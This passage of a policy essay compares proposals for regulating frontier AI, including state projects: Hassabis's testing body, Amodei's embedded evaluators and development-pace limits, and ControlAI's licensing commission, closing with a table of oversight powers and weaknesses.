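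Hassabis's plan has two further gaps when applied to a state project. It would eventually require only models deployed in the American market to pass the tests, so a laboratory could use a model internally without passing them. Thomas would close this gap by testing internal models too. The second gap is that Hassabis would have the national laboratories help with national security tests, so a laboratory might test its own model.

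### Amodei's plan and an independent commission

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government itself to have the power to block a model's release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his preferred regulator would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration and have that power from the first day, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the developer, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the plan, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

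The embedded evaluators would be the most useful part for a government project. They would have access similar to an employee's, much as the DNFSB's resident inspectors once had at the weapons sites. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with some embedded evaluators. An evaluator who works with the developers every day might start to share their views, so the overseer would need to rotate its evaluators.

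*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan as regulation for all frontier AI companies and reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would gain from rules it had helped to write. His criticism is a fair reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are bad. To cover a DOE laboratory, Congress would have to extend the law beyond companies to federal agencies and their contractors.

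ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is the closest proposal to an NRC for AI. The non-profit, which campaigns against superintelligence, wants an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. The president would nominate its commissioners, and the Senate would have to approve them. They would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. Fees from developers could fund the agency.

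Under the proposal, developers would need a licence to train any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for reducing risks and shutting the model down. A separate board of experts could order a shutdown. The agency would have a heavy workload, since Epoch AI had already counted 33 models above that threshold by mid-2025. The agency would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, which makes the proposal much more restrictive than Amodei's.

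ControlAI writes mostly about companies and doesn't explain whether a government project would need a licence. But its proposal would also require licences for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. El Capitan's peak speed is about 4.4 × 10^19, or 440 times that threshold. If the law covered government data centres, the agency could control a state training run by licensing the machine, even if the run's sponsor claimed not to be a "developer".

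The president could fire the commission's members at will because they would exercise executive power, and their staggered terms would only slow a takeover. ControlAI also accepts that Congress might put the regulator inside an existing department, such as Energy. That could recreate the AEC's conflict of interest.

### The options compared

The table compares the three working models with the AI proposals. The proposals' entries on removal assume that *Trump v. Slaughter* applies to any federal body that can stop a project.

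| Option | Power to stop work | Who can remove the overseers | Government project covered? | Private company covered? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British licensing of AWE | Yes | Ministers, within limits set by law | Yes, if a separate company runs the site | Yes | Sites run directly by the ministry are exempt |
| Cross-inspection of pathogen laboratories | Yes, by suspending registration | The president and the two departments | Yes, by name | Yes | Both departments answer to the president |
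| Pentagon test office | No, but full-rate production must wait for its report | The president, who must explain the dismissal to Congress | Yes, for major weapons | Only through weapons contracts | The secretary can cut its staff |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Yes, since the project needs its approval | The president | Yes | No | The board is part of the project's leadership |
| Hassabis's standards body | Eventually, for release in the American market | Not settled, though Thomas would leave it to the board | Doubtful, especially for internal use | Yes | A private body can't easily command a department |
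| Amodei's plan | Yes | Probably the president | Only if Congress adds federal agencies | Yes | Its rules are aimed at companies |
| ControlAI's commission | Yes, through licences and shutdown orders | The president | Unclear, but possibly through the data centre licence | Yes | The president could replace the commissioners |
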